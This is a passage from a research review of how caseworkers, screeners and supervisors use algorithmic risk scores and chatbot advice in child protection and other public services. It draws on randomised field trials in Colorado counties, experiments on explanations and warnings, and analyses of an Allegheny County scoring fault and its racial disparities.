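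EU Policy Lab (2025), a team within the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Discrimination is hard for overseers to detect partly because it is a pattern across many decisions. A bank employee who reads one recommendation to refuse a loan may be unable to tell that the system would have approved the same application under another name. A child protection supervisor who sees one referral at a time has much the same problem. This suggests that an agency should look for bias in its accumulated decisions and not rely on each reviewer to notice it. However, the participants came from banks and personnel departments, and caseworkers may have different training.

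### Explanations, warnings and a first judgement

In Selten and colleagues' experiment on police work, explanations raised trust by 0.13 points on the seven-point scale, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.40. This is discouraging, since an explanation ought to help if staff follow advice because they don't understand it. A larger experiment might find a small effect, but more trust is an improvement only when the recommendation is sound.

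*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports a more direct test, with retired police officers and members of the public using a predictive policing tool. Participants received explanations as text, pictures or both. The combined version raised the retired officers' trust in the tool without improving their decisions, and none of the three versions helped people match their trust to the tool's quality. Selten and colleagues cite one earlier study in which explanations persuaded users to follow incorrect recommendations, and another in which they helped users spot an algorithm's mistakes.

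The content of an explanation probably matters. In the robbery case, officers read that suspects often flee by the highway, which is a reason for the advice but gives them nothing to check. A screener who reads that a score of 19 rests largely on the jail record of a man in the household can compare this with the teacher's remark that he moved out. For a similar reason, Gosciak and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should quote the relevant policy word for word, so that caseworkers can verify its answer. They note that in earlier research, citations raised users' trust. They are still studying whether citations also make caseworkers more accurate, and the benefit would depend on staff having time to read the quotation.

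Warnings also have a poor record. The Wisconsin Supreme Court requires that risk scores shown to judges at sentencing carry a written warning about their limits, and Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested such a warning in a 2021 experiment. Gosciak and colleagues cite this experiment and research on misinformation, and conclude that there is limited evidence that warnings work and some risk that they reduce trust in accurate advice. The NASA students who saw "Verify" beside each instruction made just as many errors as those who did not.

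A general warning that some advice is wrong does not show staff which advice to doubt. Suppose such a warning made the Los Angeles caseworkers half as responsive to every suggestion on the 35 questions, and the chatbot was right 80 per cent of the time. They would lose about 14 points of accuracy by ignoring correct suggestions and recover only about 2 by resisting wrong ones. A useful warning has to identify the suggestions that are likely to be wrong. Confidence scores, which estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, are meant to do this, but Gosciak and colleagues cite evidence that they may not improve accuracy when people and the model tend to make similar mistakes.

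The evidence is better for changing when people see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing functions*, features that make people think before they can accept a recommendation. Participants chose ingredients to make meals healthier, with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide on their own before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These features significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing people an explanation.

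In the same experiment, the designs that improved performance tended to be the ones people trusted and liked less, so an agency that chose a display by asking staff which they preferred might pick a less effective one. The features also mainly helped people with a high *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. An office that makes everyone decide first may therefore see most of the improvement among staff who already tend to think cases through.

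Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared several ways of presenting a risk assessment for pretrial release and for lending. In one version, participants made their own prediction before seeing the assessment. Some of the changes improved performance. But under every version, including that one, participants could not judge the accuracy of the assessment or of their own predictions, did not rely on the assessment more when it was performing well, and responded to it in a biased way.

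Requiring a first judgement may also make caseworkers stubborn. Logg and colleagues observed that people who have already made an estimate usually move only about a third of the way towards advice. A caseworker who has committed to a wrong answer may then reject a correct suggestion that she would otherwise have accepted. A required first judgement is therefore most useful where staff are already fairly good and the tool's mistakes are persuasive, as with the easy SNAP questions. On the hard questions, which caseworkers without the tool answered correctly 22 per cent of the time, it could do more harm than good.

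### What an invented case leaves out

Real cases take much longer than hypothetical ones. Caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment took a median of 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it, while a typical Allegheny referral takes 30 to 60 minutes. Screeners spend that time calling people back and searching old files. A vignette puts all the evidence on one page, so participants cannot stop searching too early. If caseworkers in real offices defer mainly by leaving records unopened, these experiments may understate how much they defer.

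Most online participants also have no caller waiting and no supervisor who will ask them to justify the decision. Going by the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, the caller might increase reliance on automated advice and the supervisor might reduce it, but a vignette can't show which effect would be stronger.

Blame is especially hard to reproduce in an experiment. An experimenter can pay people for correct answers, but the penalty is usually the same for a missed case and an unnecessary one. Staff who follow scores that are too low and scores that are too high equally often in an exercise might follow the high ones much more often at work, where they fear an inquiry after a child's death.

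Participants are also new to the tool. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias has mainly appeared in fields where people have used highly reliable systems for a long time, and they recommend studying how repeated use changes officials' behaviour. A police officer who sees three recommendations in one sitting has had no chance to grow complacent, or to remember a past recommendation that went badly wrong. The experiments also leave out colleagues. In a team discussion like Colorado's, one member who knew the family could have corrected the others or persuaded them to reject a sound score.

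Finally, people in an experiment cannot stop using the tool. The Los Angeles caseworkers automatically saw a prewritten suggestion, checked for clarity, beside every question. During a 14-week pilot of the chatbot in everyday use, staff tended to use it less over time, according to Digital Government Hub.

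## Field trials that showed the score in some cases and hid it in others

At work, unlike in an experiment, caseworkers can stop looking at a tool they find unhelpful, so researchers need trials in working agencies to learn how a score affects real decisions. They have run few such trials. The most informative ones computed a score for every case but displayed it for only some.

### Why compute a score and then hide it

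Suppose an agency introduces a score in March, and by June its staff are investigating more high-scoring families than they did in February. The score may have caused the change, but so may a new director, a child's death in the news, or the start of the school holidays, when teachers stop calling in reports. If the agency instead shows the score on a random selection of reports and hides it on the rest, these other influences affect both groups about equally, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from showing the score.

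If an agency stores the scores it hides, it can compare families with the same score, such as 18, whose teams did or did not see it. If it left half its reports unscored, it could compare only overall totals. If teams investigate 45 of every 100 high-scoring families when the score is hidden and 60 when they can see it, displaying the score added 15 investigations per 100 families. A shadow deployment would also supply the 45, which is the baseline agreement, but not the 60, because that requires someone to see the score.

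The difference between the two groups of cases is a net figure, because changes towards the score and away from it can offset each other. It also does not show which changed decisions were mistakes.

Staff will not look at every score available to them, so researchers have to decide how to count the cases in which nobody looked. Comparing the cases in which staff looked with all the others would be misleading, because teams may look up a score mainly when a report worries them. Researchers usually estimate the *intention-to-treat effect*, the average effect of making the score available, whether or not anyone used it. This compares the two groups as they were randomly assigned. The estimate is also useful to agencies, which can offer a tool but can't be sure that staff will consult it.

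### A Colorado trial that followed children to hospital

Grimon and Mills used this design in the Colorado county whose advisory tool was described earlier. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) identifies the county as Larimer. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Three or four teams met each weekday morning to review the new reports, and a team member typed each report's number into the tool. The tool displayed the children's scores only if the family was in the intervention group. For families in the control group, the note-taker was supposed to write "No Score". Staff knew about the trial and knew that the families with visible scores were chosen at random.

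The software randomly assigned whole households, identified through the mother, to have their scores shown or hidden, and a family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. This mattered because the children averaged 2.2 reports each during the trial. If the software had randomized each report separately, only one in eight families with three reports would have gone through the trial without a visible score.

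Teams wrote down a score in 73 per cent of the cases where they could see one. They probably consulted the score more often than that, because some teams will have looked at it without recording it.

Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records. They counted visits from 30 days after each child entered the trial, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit for an old injury. Children in the control group averaged 0.166 hospital visits for injury. Those whose team could see the score averaged 0.034 fewer, a difference of 21 per cent. The p-value was 0.068, so a difference at least this large would turn up about seven times in 100 if the display had no effect. The 95 per cent interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from about 43 per cent fewer visits to about 2 per cent more. In a January 2025 draft, Grimon and Mills had reported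 29 per cent fewer visits, so the estimate depends to some extent on choices made in the analysis.

Overall, teams investigated about 30 per cent of the children in both groups, so any protection the score gave children did not come from more investigations. The trial also found no significant effect on later reports or on removals from home, but removals were so rare that the trial could easily have missed even a large change in them.

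### How firm the hospital result is

Injuries were one of six kinds of hospital visit that Grimon and Mills had chosen in advance as signs of possible maltreatment. The others were high-priority admissions, emergency visits that ordinary care might have prevented, visits involving drugs or alcohol, visits for assault or self-harm, and the rare visits in which a doctor recorded maltreatment. All six fell by 12 to 44 per cent when teams could see the score, but none of the differences was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

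Their main result combines the six in a *harm index*. For each kind of visit, they subtracted the control group's average from the child's count and divided by the control group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the counts vary:

standardised count = (child's count − control average) ÷ control standard deviation

The index is the average of the six standardised counts, rescaled so that the control group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Making the score available lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Teams recorded a score in 73 per cent of cases. If the tool made a difference only in those cases, it lowered the index there by about 0.07 standard deviations (0.05 divided by 0.73). For comparison, children whom the agency removed from home during the trial had an index 0.46 higher than the other children.

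Standardising gives rare events a large weight. Since hardly any child has a visit with a maltreatment code, one such visit raises the index far more than one ordinary high-priority admission does. One visit can also count several times. A child who comes to the emergency room after an assault may add to the totals for high-priority admissions, injuries and intentional harm. Grimon and Mills defend this on the ground that trouble of several kinds at once is a better sign of maltreatment than any single visit, which is reasonable. But they had not specified the index before the trial, only its parts. Other reasonable choices give somewhat different results:

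| How harm is counted | p-value |
|---|---|
| Harm index, as reported | 0.046 |
| Harm index, leaving out the first 60 days | 0.027 |
| Harm index, including the first 30 days | 0.055 |
| Sum of visits in all six categories | 0.051 |
| Number of separate visits, each counted once | 0.100 |
| Harm index, if children who switched groups by mistake had no relevant visits | 0.101 |

All these estimates point towards less harm, so the choice of index did not create the effect. But several are not statistically significant at the conventional level, so the result is best treated as promising evidence from one county.

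The share of children with the worst outcomes, those in the top one per cent of the index, was 60 per cent lower when teams could see the score (p = 0.004). If this effect is real, it is the most important finding in the trial, since most children with a recorded maltreatment diagnosis were in that group. However, the group contained only about 47 of the 4,681 children, and Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison in advance.

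The random assignment also went wrong in places. For the first few months the software overwrote some families' status, and Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children whose original group they could not recover. A repair in March 2021 then caused the software to assign children with no listed mother one by one, and to move all the siblings into the intervention group if any of them had been assigned to it. A set of three such siblings had a one in eight chance of ending up in the control group, when it should have been one in two. Grimon and Mills adjusted for the number of siblings in these families, which should remove the imbalance, and the two groups looked alike on the characteristics they checked. Another problem was that eighty children, shown in the last row of the table, moved from the control group to the intervention group during the trial.

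The trial contains a check on whether seeing the score mattered. In 11 per cent of intervention cases, the team tried to view the score but couldn't because of a temporary fault. These children did about as well as the control group, as one would expect if the score was responsible for the benefit. But the check is weak, because the interval around that result is wide enough to include the trial's main effect.

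### Teams that worked both with and without scores

The same staff handled both groups of families, often within the same hour. If a team learned from the scored cases to pay more attention to a family's history, it might have done the same in the unscored cases. The control group would then have benefited from the tool, and the trial would understate the tool's effect.

The trial could also be biased in the opposite direction and overstate the tool's benefit. A team that was used to scores might have put less work into a report marked "No Score", or felt less sure of its judgement. Decisions in the control group would then have been worse than those made in an office that had never had the tool.

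Grimon and Mills looked for both problems. If learning had improved the control group's decisions, the gap between the groups should have narrowed as the trial went on. The estimated benefit was about the same for children who entered in the first, second and third quarters of the trial. It vanished for the last quarter, but those children had little time to appear in hospital records before the data ended. If scored cases had drawn effort away from unscored ones, unscored children should have done worse on days when the team saw many scores, and they did not. The length of discussion, about 20 minutes on average, did not differ significantly between the groups. The intervals around all these results are wide. Workers said in interviews that they had not consciously changed how they handled unscored reports, but they may have done so without realizing it.

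A 17-month trial can't show what happens to staff who work with scores for ten years, or who join an agency that has always had them. An agency that permanently hid the score in a random share of cases could track these effects for longer, though its staff, like those in the trial, would work on some cases with scores and some without.

### Black children with low scores

The Colorado trial offers some evidence that a score can correct a stereotype, although people may also accept a score more readily when it fits one, as earlier sections described. In the control group, the investigation rate was about 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for other children, and the gap was widest among children with below-median scores. When teams could see the scores, they investigated low-scoring Black children at much the same rate as other low-scoring children. Grimon and Mills suggest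 that the score gave workers a different reference point.

The evidence is thin. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Grimon and Mills give the original gap for low-scoring children as 60 percentage points in their text but 43 in their regression table. Across all scores, the gap between Black children and others fell by an estimated 13 points, but the interval around that estimate easily includes no change. An earlier version of the work also reported a highly significant reduction in differences in harm between groups, but that result came from a software error. The corrected reductions are still large but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

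### Douglas County, where chance assigned the team

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran a similar trial in another Colorado county, Douglas. The county's tool also predicted removal from home within two years on a scale of 1 to 20. A score of 20 meant a 35 per cent chance of removal in Douglas, compared with 48 per cent in Larimer. The trials differed mainly in how they randomised access to the scores. According to Grimon and Mills, the Douglas trial randomised teams by the day, so on a given day a team had access to the scores for all its reports or for none.

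Showing scores to some teams and not others means that no team has to switch between two ways of working in the middle of a meeting. But a family whose first report went to a team without scores might come before a team with scores the following month, so the control group gradually fills with families whose reports have also been reviewed with scores. Since repeat reports make up most of the workload, it becomes hard to link the tool to anything that happens to a child months later.

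Assigning teams also makes a trial less precise than its number of reports suggests. Reports that go through one meeting share the same people, the same mood and the same shortage of investigators, so their outcomes resemble one another. Statisticians express the loss as a *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (reports per meeting − 1) × correlation within a meeting

With five reports per meeting and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so 1,000 reports carry about as much information as 714 independent ones. The correlation is invented for illustration, but five reports is about the average in the Douglas meetings that researchers recorded and transcribed during the trial. The Covid-19 pandemic also disrupted the trial. Grimon and Mills judge that, for these reasons, it had too little statistical power to detect effects on what later happened to children. Finding no such effects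 would therefore be weak evidence about whether the tool helped them.

The trial found that access to the score changed investigation rates somewhat and made discussions slightly shorter. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services estimates the saving at about 5 per cent of the processing time per report, which would be one minute in a 20-minute discussion. The department counts this as a gain in efficiency, which it may be if the score spared staff a search through old files that would have told them the same thing. It would be a bad sign if staff were skipping searches that would have told them something new, and processing times alone can't show which happened. The department also relays an observation that staff relied on the score less when they had better information from other sources, which counts against the more worrying explanation. Wildeman and his co-authors later described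 the trial's effects as "unexpectedly modest".

### Mornings with a score and afternoons without one

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where screening teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers met in the morning and in the afternoon. Because of a technical limitation in the county's case management system, the tool could display scores only in the morning sessions.

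Morning and afternoon reports may differ in other ways. Haim and Vaithianathan therefore used a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much each session changed after the tool arrived:

effect = (morning after − morning before) − (afternoon after − afternoon before)

Suppose, using invented figures, that teams investigated 40 per cent of low-risk reports in the morning and 38 per cent in the afternoon before the launch, and 34 and 36 per cent afterwards. The morning rate fell by six points and the afternoon rate by two, so the estimated effect of the score is a fall of four points. This comparison removes any permanent difference between the sessions and the effect of anything that changes both equally.

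The method assumes that the two sessions would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That would be false if, for instance, supervisors began sending puzzling reports to the morning session so that the team could see a score. Analysts also have to know which session handled each report before the launch. If the old records don't include this and someone has to infer it, some reports will end up in the wrong group, and the estimated effect will usually be too small. A trial that assigns reports at random avoids both problems.

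The data covered 2020 to 2023 and contained about 130,000 observations, one for each person on each report. A report that named four people counted four times, although the team made only one decision about it, so the number of independent decisions was much lower.

Haim and Vaithianathan found that showing teams the score had a small effect on decisions about low-risk reports and none on decisions about higher-risk ones. When teams could see the score, they investigated fewer low-risk reports and put more of those they did investigate on a less intrusive track. Fear of blame would produce the opposite pattern. One possible reason for the result is that the score leaves out what the caller has said. A team therefore can't use a high score as legal grounds for an investigation, though a low score may reassure a team that was already inclined to close the report.

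The drop in investigations of low-scoring families could result from good triage, or from omission errors if teams stopped looking for danger once they saw a low score. Distinguishing the two would require data on what happened to the children whose reports the teams closed because of the score.

The effects were strongest in the first months and then faded. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that office routines and workers' discretion limited the tool's influence. On that view, staff paid attention to the score while it was new and then returned to their old habits, so the morning investigation rate should have climbed back to its old level. Another possibility is that the tool's influence spread between sessions, because the county's workforce served both. Staff who learned in the morning that certain families rarely came to harm could apply the lesson in the afternoon, and the gap would then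 have closed because the afternoon rate came down.

Rhema Vaithianathan leads the Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland, whose team developed the tools used in Allegheny, Douglas and Larimer counties, so she has an interest in how such tools perform. However, she and Haim reported small, short-lived effects, which a developer would not hope for. Grimon and Mills do not work for the centre, but it ran the software that assigned families in their trial, and their study is part of a wider research programme that Vaithianathan helps to lead. No independent team has yet replicated the Colorado hospital result.

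### Swiss caseworkers who kept their own counsel

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (2009), by Stefanie Behncke, Markus Frölich and Michael Lechner, reports a trial in Swiss employment offices. The system predicted how each unemployed person would fare after each available programme, such as a training course or a temporary job, and suggested the one with the best forecast, rather than ranking people by risk. Within each pilot office, a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers received these suggestions. They remained free to choose any programme.

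Assigning caseworkers instead of cases has the advantage that no caseworker alternates between having advice and not having it. Caseworkers with advice can still influence colleagues without it by talking to them. There are also far fewer caseworkers than clients, so a few unusually good or bad caseworkers can affect the result.

The caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions. Behncke and her colleagues concluded that staff would need stronger incentives to follow such a system.

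When few people follow advice, a trial provides almost no evidence about whether the advice is good. Suppose one client in ten enters a different programme because of the system, and that this raises those clients' chances of finding work by five percentage points. The intention-to-treat effect would be half a point, which is too small for most trials to distinguish from zero. It would be wrong for an agency to conclude from such a result that the tool is useless, or to order staff to follow it on the assumption that they had been rejecting good advice. To find out whether the advice is good, the agency would have to get more caseworkers to follow it, through random assignment or incentives, and then see whether their clients found more work.

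### Better outcomes without closer adherence

In the Larimer trial, when the score was hidden, teams investigated children with high scores at about the same rate as children with low ones, and showing the score changed this very little. An early draft reported that teams became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the score, but that result came from including 544 children whose reports went to an overflow group that did not use the tool. An auditor who measured only how often decisions agreed with the score would have concluded that staff ignored the tool, and might have accused them of algorithm aversion.

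The flat pattern has ordinary causes. The law requires an investigation for some allegations and forbids it for others, whatever the family's history. The agency also already knows many high-scoring families well. Of the children with the highest score, 30 per cent had been through an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have added little. The score also doesn't predict how much an investigator's visit would help, which matters to a team that can make only a limited number of visits.

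A team can choose better without changing how often it agrees with the score. For example, a team might be considering 20 children who all score 19, with time to investigate six. With the score hidden, it picks six children, two of whom are in danger. With the score visible, it thinks harder about what has changed in each family and picks six children, four of whom are in danger. Its rate of agreement with the score is the same both times because it investigates 30 per cent of the group.

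Grimon and Mills found signs of this kind of improvement, first among the children whom teams decided not to investigate. Random assignment had made the two groups similar at the start, so if these children later had fewer hospital visits in one group, that group's teams had probably been better at recognising which families were safe. When teams could see the score, these children's harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower, though this was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Investigators also found injuries in 6 per cent of the children they investigated in the control group and about five percentage points more in the intervention group, even though they did not normally know the score.

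The contrast was sharpest for uninvestigated children with a score of 20. In the control group, their harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so teams had been missing some children in serious trouble. In the intervention group, it was about 0.1 above average (p = 0.070 for the difference). The teams had not investigated more of the children who scored 20, so they had apparently become better at telling which of them they could safely leave alone.

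It is less clear how the score helped them do so. The teams' notes mentioned siblings and custody in about 59 per cent of control cases, and 4 percentage points more often when the score was visible. The use of words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose by a similar amount. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's past, and so left them more attention for what the caller had just described. This fits their finding that the benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those whose notes contained question marks or words like "unclear". But a team that has just read out a number based on family history might well write "prior" more often without thinking any differently. Seeing any score, high or low, might also have reminded workers to consider the past, and Grimon and Mills accept that they can't rule this out.

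The researchers also asked whether the teams should have followed the score more closely. They could not test this in a trial, because a rule based on the score alone would have broken state law. Instead, they used the control group to estimate what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Where the teams' real decision matched this rule, the researchers already knew the outcome. Where a team had investigated a child whom the rule would have skipped, they assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm, which favours the rule. For children whom the rule would have added, they tried a range of possible benefits. Even with the assumption in its favour, the rule did no better than the teams who could see the score, unless a visit had implausibly large benefits. The difference was not statistically significant, so the calculation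 does not prove that the teams were better, but it does remove the main reason for pressing them to defer more to the score.

A more recent trial found that decisions did move towards the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised whether supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny saw the score, across 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw it, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, with little change for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened.

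Both trials found better targeting, but only Baron and colleagues also found closer adherence to the score. This may be partly because the supervisors in Northampton County were making a different decision from the Larimer teams, who only chose whether to send an investigator. The two trials also measured success differently. Fewer reports may mean that children were safer, but some of the fall could result from the foster placements, since a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that neighbours and teachers were reporting. Grimon and Mills relied on hospital records because this problem affects them less.

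## Records of staff decisions in deployed systems

Few agencies have run a trial, but most that use a risk score build up records of what staff decided after seeing it. These records come from ordinary work and cover many more cases than the trials do, but nobody hid the score at random, so analysts have to find another comparison. In Allegheny County, they could use a software fault that no researcher could ethically have introduced, which caused the county's tool to display wrong scores on some live referrals until February 2019.

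### How the Allegheny tool came to show wrong scores

The first version of the tool scored both the risk of removal and the risk of another report, and showed the screener the higher score. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool also labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in", but a screener could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

To compute the scores, the software looked up each person's history in the county's databases while the screener worked on the referral. Some of these searches wrongly returned zero, so a family with three earlier reports could be scored as having none. The resulting scores were too low more often than too high. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct history by opening the records themselves.

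For each referral, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score the screener saw at the time (the *shown score*) with the score the same model produced when rerun later with the correct inputs (the *recalculated score*). The tool underestimated a referral if the shown score was lower than the recalculated one, and overestimated it if the shown score was higher.

The researchers excluded referrals without a score, those the law required the county to investigate, and those about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 referrals on which staff had a real choice.

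Staff screened in 66 per cent of the referrals that the tool labelled mandatory, so they overrode about one label in three. They screened in 57 per cent of the referrals that received the label only because of the fault.

The contrast was larger among referrals with shown scores of 11 to 15. Staff screened in almost 60 per cent of those that the tool had underestimated, but about 30 per cent of the others. Among the families that investigators visited, the county opened a case for services for more than half of those underestimated, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Investigators do not see the score, so it cannot have influenced them directly.

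Staff were less successful at spotting scores that were too high. They screened in referrals with overestimated scores about as often as correctly scored ones, except at the very top of the scale.

### Why the fault cannot show how staff would have decided alone

Staff must have used information other than the displayed score, either from the caller or from the records. If they had blindly followed the display, they would have investigated referrals with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the recalculated score, but the rates differed, at 60 and 30 per cent.

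The wrong scores may have influenced staff despite the gap, because the records do not show what staff would have decided without a score. If staff would have investigated 75 per cent of the underestimated referrals had they seen no score, the low scores prevented 15 investigations in every 100 of these referrals, and some of those missed investigations would be omission errors. If staff would have investigated 60 per cent anyway, the low scores did no harm.

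Decisions from before the tool's launch do not provide the missing baseline, because nobody can tell which of the older referrals the fault would have affected. Analysts can compute correct scores for those referrals, but neither the county nor the researchers have been able to reproduce the fault.

The fault was also more likely to affect families with long histories, because a search that wrongly returns zero makes no difference to a family whose true count is zero. These families may have worried staff for reasons that no version of the score captured.

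The recalculated score may also include information that arrived after the decision. For example, an investigation might identify a different adult as the suspected perpetrator, and that adult's record would raise the recalculated score. The referral would then look like one whose risk the tool had underestimated and the screener had recognized, even though the screener had noticed nothing. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes probably affected scores less than the faulty searches did. If they are right, later information can explain only part of the gap.

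### The reanalysis and the 41 false labels

De-Arteaga and colleagues later reanalysed 12,680 referrals from before the launch and 10,946 from after it, using regression to control for the month, the type of allegation and the individual screener. The displayed score was exactly right for only 22 per cent of the later referrals, too low for 53 per cent and too high for 24 per cent. Most of the errors were small, and only about 10 per cent of cases were off by more than five points. Staff who followed a slightly wrong score, such as a 14 that should have been 16, would rarely have made a serious mistake as a result.

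The researchers again found little sign of omission errors. Among referrals with the same recalculated score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the tool had shown too low a number as when it had shown the right one. This is probably because the fault affected families who were at greater risk than even the corrected score suggested, not because a low number made staff keener to investigate. The results of the investigations support this explanation, since the odds that the county would provide services or reopen an old case were about 2.8 times as high for these families.

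The result was less reassuring where closing a report required a supervisor's approval. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for referrals with a false mandatory label as for comparable referrals without one. Once investigated, the falsely labelled families also seemed less likely to need services. This is the pattern to expect from commission errors, and the researchers describe a slight tendency towards automation bias. But only 41 referrals had a false label, and neither result met the researchers' significance threshold of p < 0.01.

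The small number of referrals also weakens the comparison between 66 and 57 per cent. If the 57 per cent came from about 41 referrals, its 95 per cent interval would run from roughly 42 to 72 per cent, which includes 66. The original finding that staff resisted false labels is therefore about as uncertain as the later finding that they sometimes followed such labels.

The two findings are also compatible. If staff would investigate 40 per cent of a certain group of referrals without a label, and a false label raised this to 57 per cent, they would be deferring to the label in 17 cases out of 100. They would still investigate more of the correctly labelled referrals, say 66 per cent, because those families are at higher risk. An analyst who compared false labels with correct ones would therefore see resistance to false labels, even though comparing the same referrals with and without a false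 label would show that staff defer to it.

The first version puts the overall investigation rate at around 45 per cent both before and after the launch, while the reanalysis puts it at 63 per cent before and 57 per cent after, so figures from the two versions should not be mixed. Other studies of the same hotline report rates close to 45 per cent.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff coped as well as they did. Screeners had the access and time to look up the correct records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool also did not explain the score. An explanation listing "earlier reports: 0" might have exposed the fault to anyone who knew the family, or persuaded a busy screener that she need not check.

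### Screeners who had never worked without the tool

If staff who worked before the tool was introduced are better protected against bad scores, that protection will disappear as they leave. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, looked for such a difference among 76 Allegheny screeners who handled 28,736 referrals between December 2016 and December 2019. They classed 11 screeners as senior, with at least 300 referrals before the launch and 300 after it, and 16 as junior, with at least 300 referrals but no experience before the launch. The other 49 were mostly temporary staff.

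Senior screeners investigated more families than junior ones did, although their referrals had nearly the same average score (13.3 and 13.0). After allowing for the allegations and other features of the referral, the difference was about 10 percentage points for a score of 1 and 4 points for a score of 20.

Junior screeners' decisions also followed the score a little more closely. Their investigation rate rose by 1.1 percentage points with each extra point on the scale, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners. Over the whole scale, that amounts to about 21 percentage points for juniors and 15 for seniors. The difference is barely large enough to distinguish from chance.

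Newer staff may rely more on the tool, or they may give more weight to the same family history that the score summarises. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave complex cases to senior screeners, who may therefore have had more reason to investigate a family with a low score. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of maltreatment, so they could not say which group decided better.

Among referrals without a mandatory label, senior screeners investigated families whose scores the fault had made too low 14 percentage points more often than families correctly given the same scores. The difference was 15 points for junior screeners and 14 for temporary staff. This counts against the idea that only people trained without a score can notice a bad one. However, if the fault mostly affected families whose allegations or records were alarming anyway, all three groups would have investigated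 them more often without noticing the error.

For referrals with the mandatory label, supervisors seemed slightly more willing to close an overestimated case when a senior screener had handled it, possibly because experienced screeners argue their position better. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

### Did staff reduce racial disparities, or did the tool?

Several groups of researchers have used Allegheny's records to study the gap between Black and white families, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, a different team from Cheng and Chouldechova, argued that staff had reduced disparities in the tool's recommendations. According to a summary by one of the team, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, the county would have investigated 68 per cent of Black children and 50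 per cent of white children if it had let the tool decide every case between August 2016 and May 2018. Staff who used the tool investigated 50 and 43 per cent respectively.

The hypothetical automatic system would select many more children for investigation than staff did, so the comparison is uneven. The reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues avoids this by assuming the tool would select as many referrals as staff did, starting with the highest scores. The gap is still wider for the tool alone.

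| Who decides | Black children (%) | Other children (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (GroupLens) | 68 | 50 | 18 |
| Staff with the tool (GroupLens) | 50 | 43 | 7 |
| Tool alone, same total as staff (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | 66 | 51 | 15 |
| Staff with the tool (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | 62 | 53 | 9 |
| Staff before the tool (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | 68 | 59 | 9 |

In the GroupLens rows, "other children" means white children. The unit in the De-Arteaga rows is the referral, which counts as Black if it includes at least one Black child.

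In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) call the comparison with an automatic system purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They used 79,725 discretionary referrals from 2010 to September 2019 to test whether the racial gap in staff's own decisions changed when the tool was introduced. Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child but no Black child. The tool's introduction reduced this gap by 3.3 points, or about 31 per cent. Among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, the gap fell by 6.0 points, or 65 per cent.

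Both teams could be right, because the tool can widen one kind of gap and narrow another. Black families in Allegheny have higher scores on average, so a system that investigated everyone above a threshold would investigate more of them. But suppose staff investigated 70 per cent of high-scoring Black families and 60 per cent of high-scoring white families before the tool. A rule that makes investigation the default might raise both figures to 80 per cent. The gap between families with the same score would disappear because the rate for white families would rise more.

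This also means that a smaller gap does not necessarily mean fewer investigations of Black families. To see whether children were better off, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted referrals that staff closed but where a child was removed within six months. These fell from 1.50 to 1.17 per cent of white referrals, and from 3.02 to 2.70 per cent of Black referrals. Investigations that substantiated no allegation also fell, by 18 per cent for both groups. Both changes suggest better targeting, although counting removals after closure captures only the mistakes that the agency later discovered.

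The reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in the racial gap after the launch. This is weaker evidence against Rittenhouse and colleagues than it appears, because the reanalysis covered only three years and its estimates were too imprecise to exclude a fall of about three points. The fall may also not have lasted. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' yearly figures, the overall gap dropped sharply when the tool was introduced and then widened part of the way back, while the reduction among the highest-scoring referrals appeared to persist.

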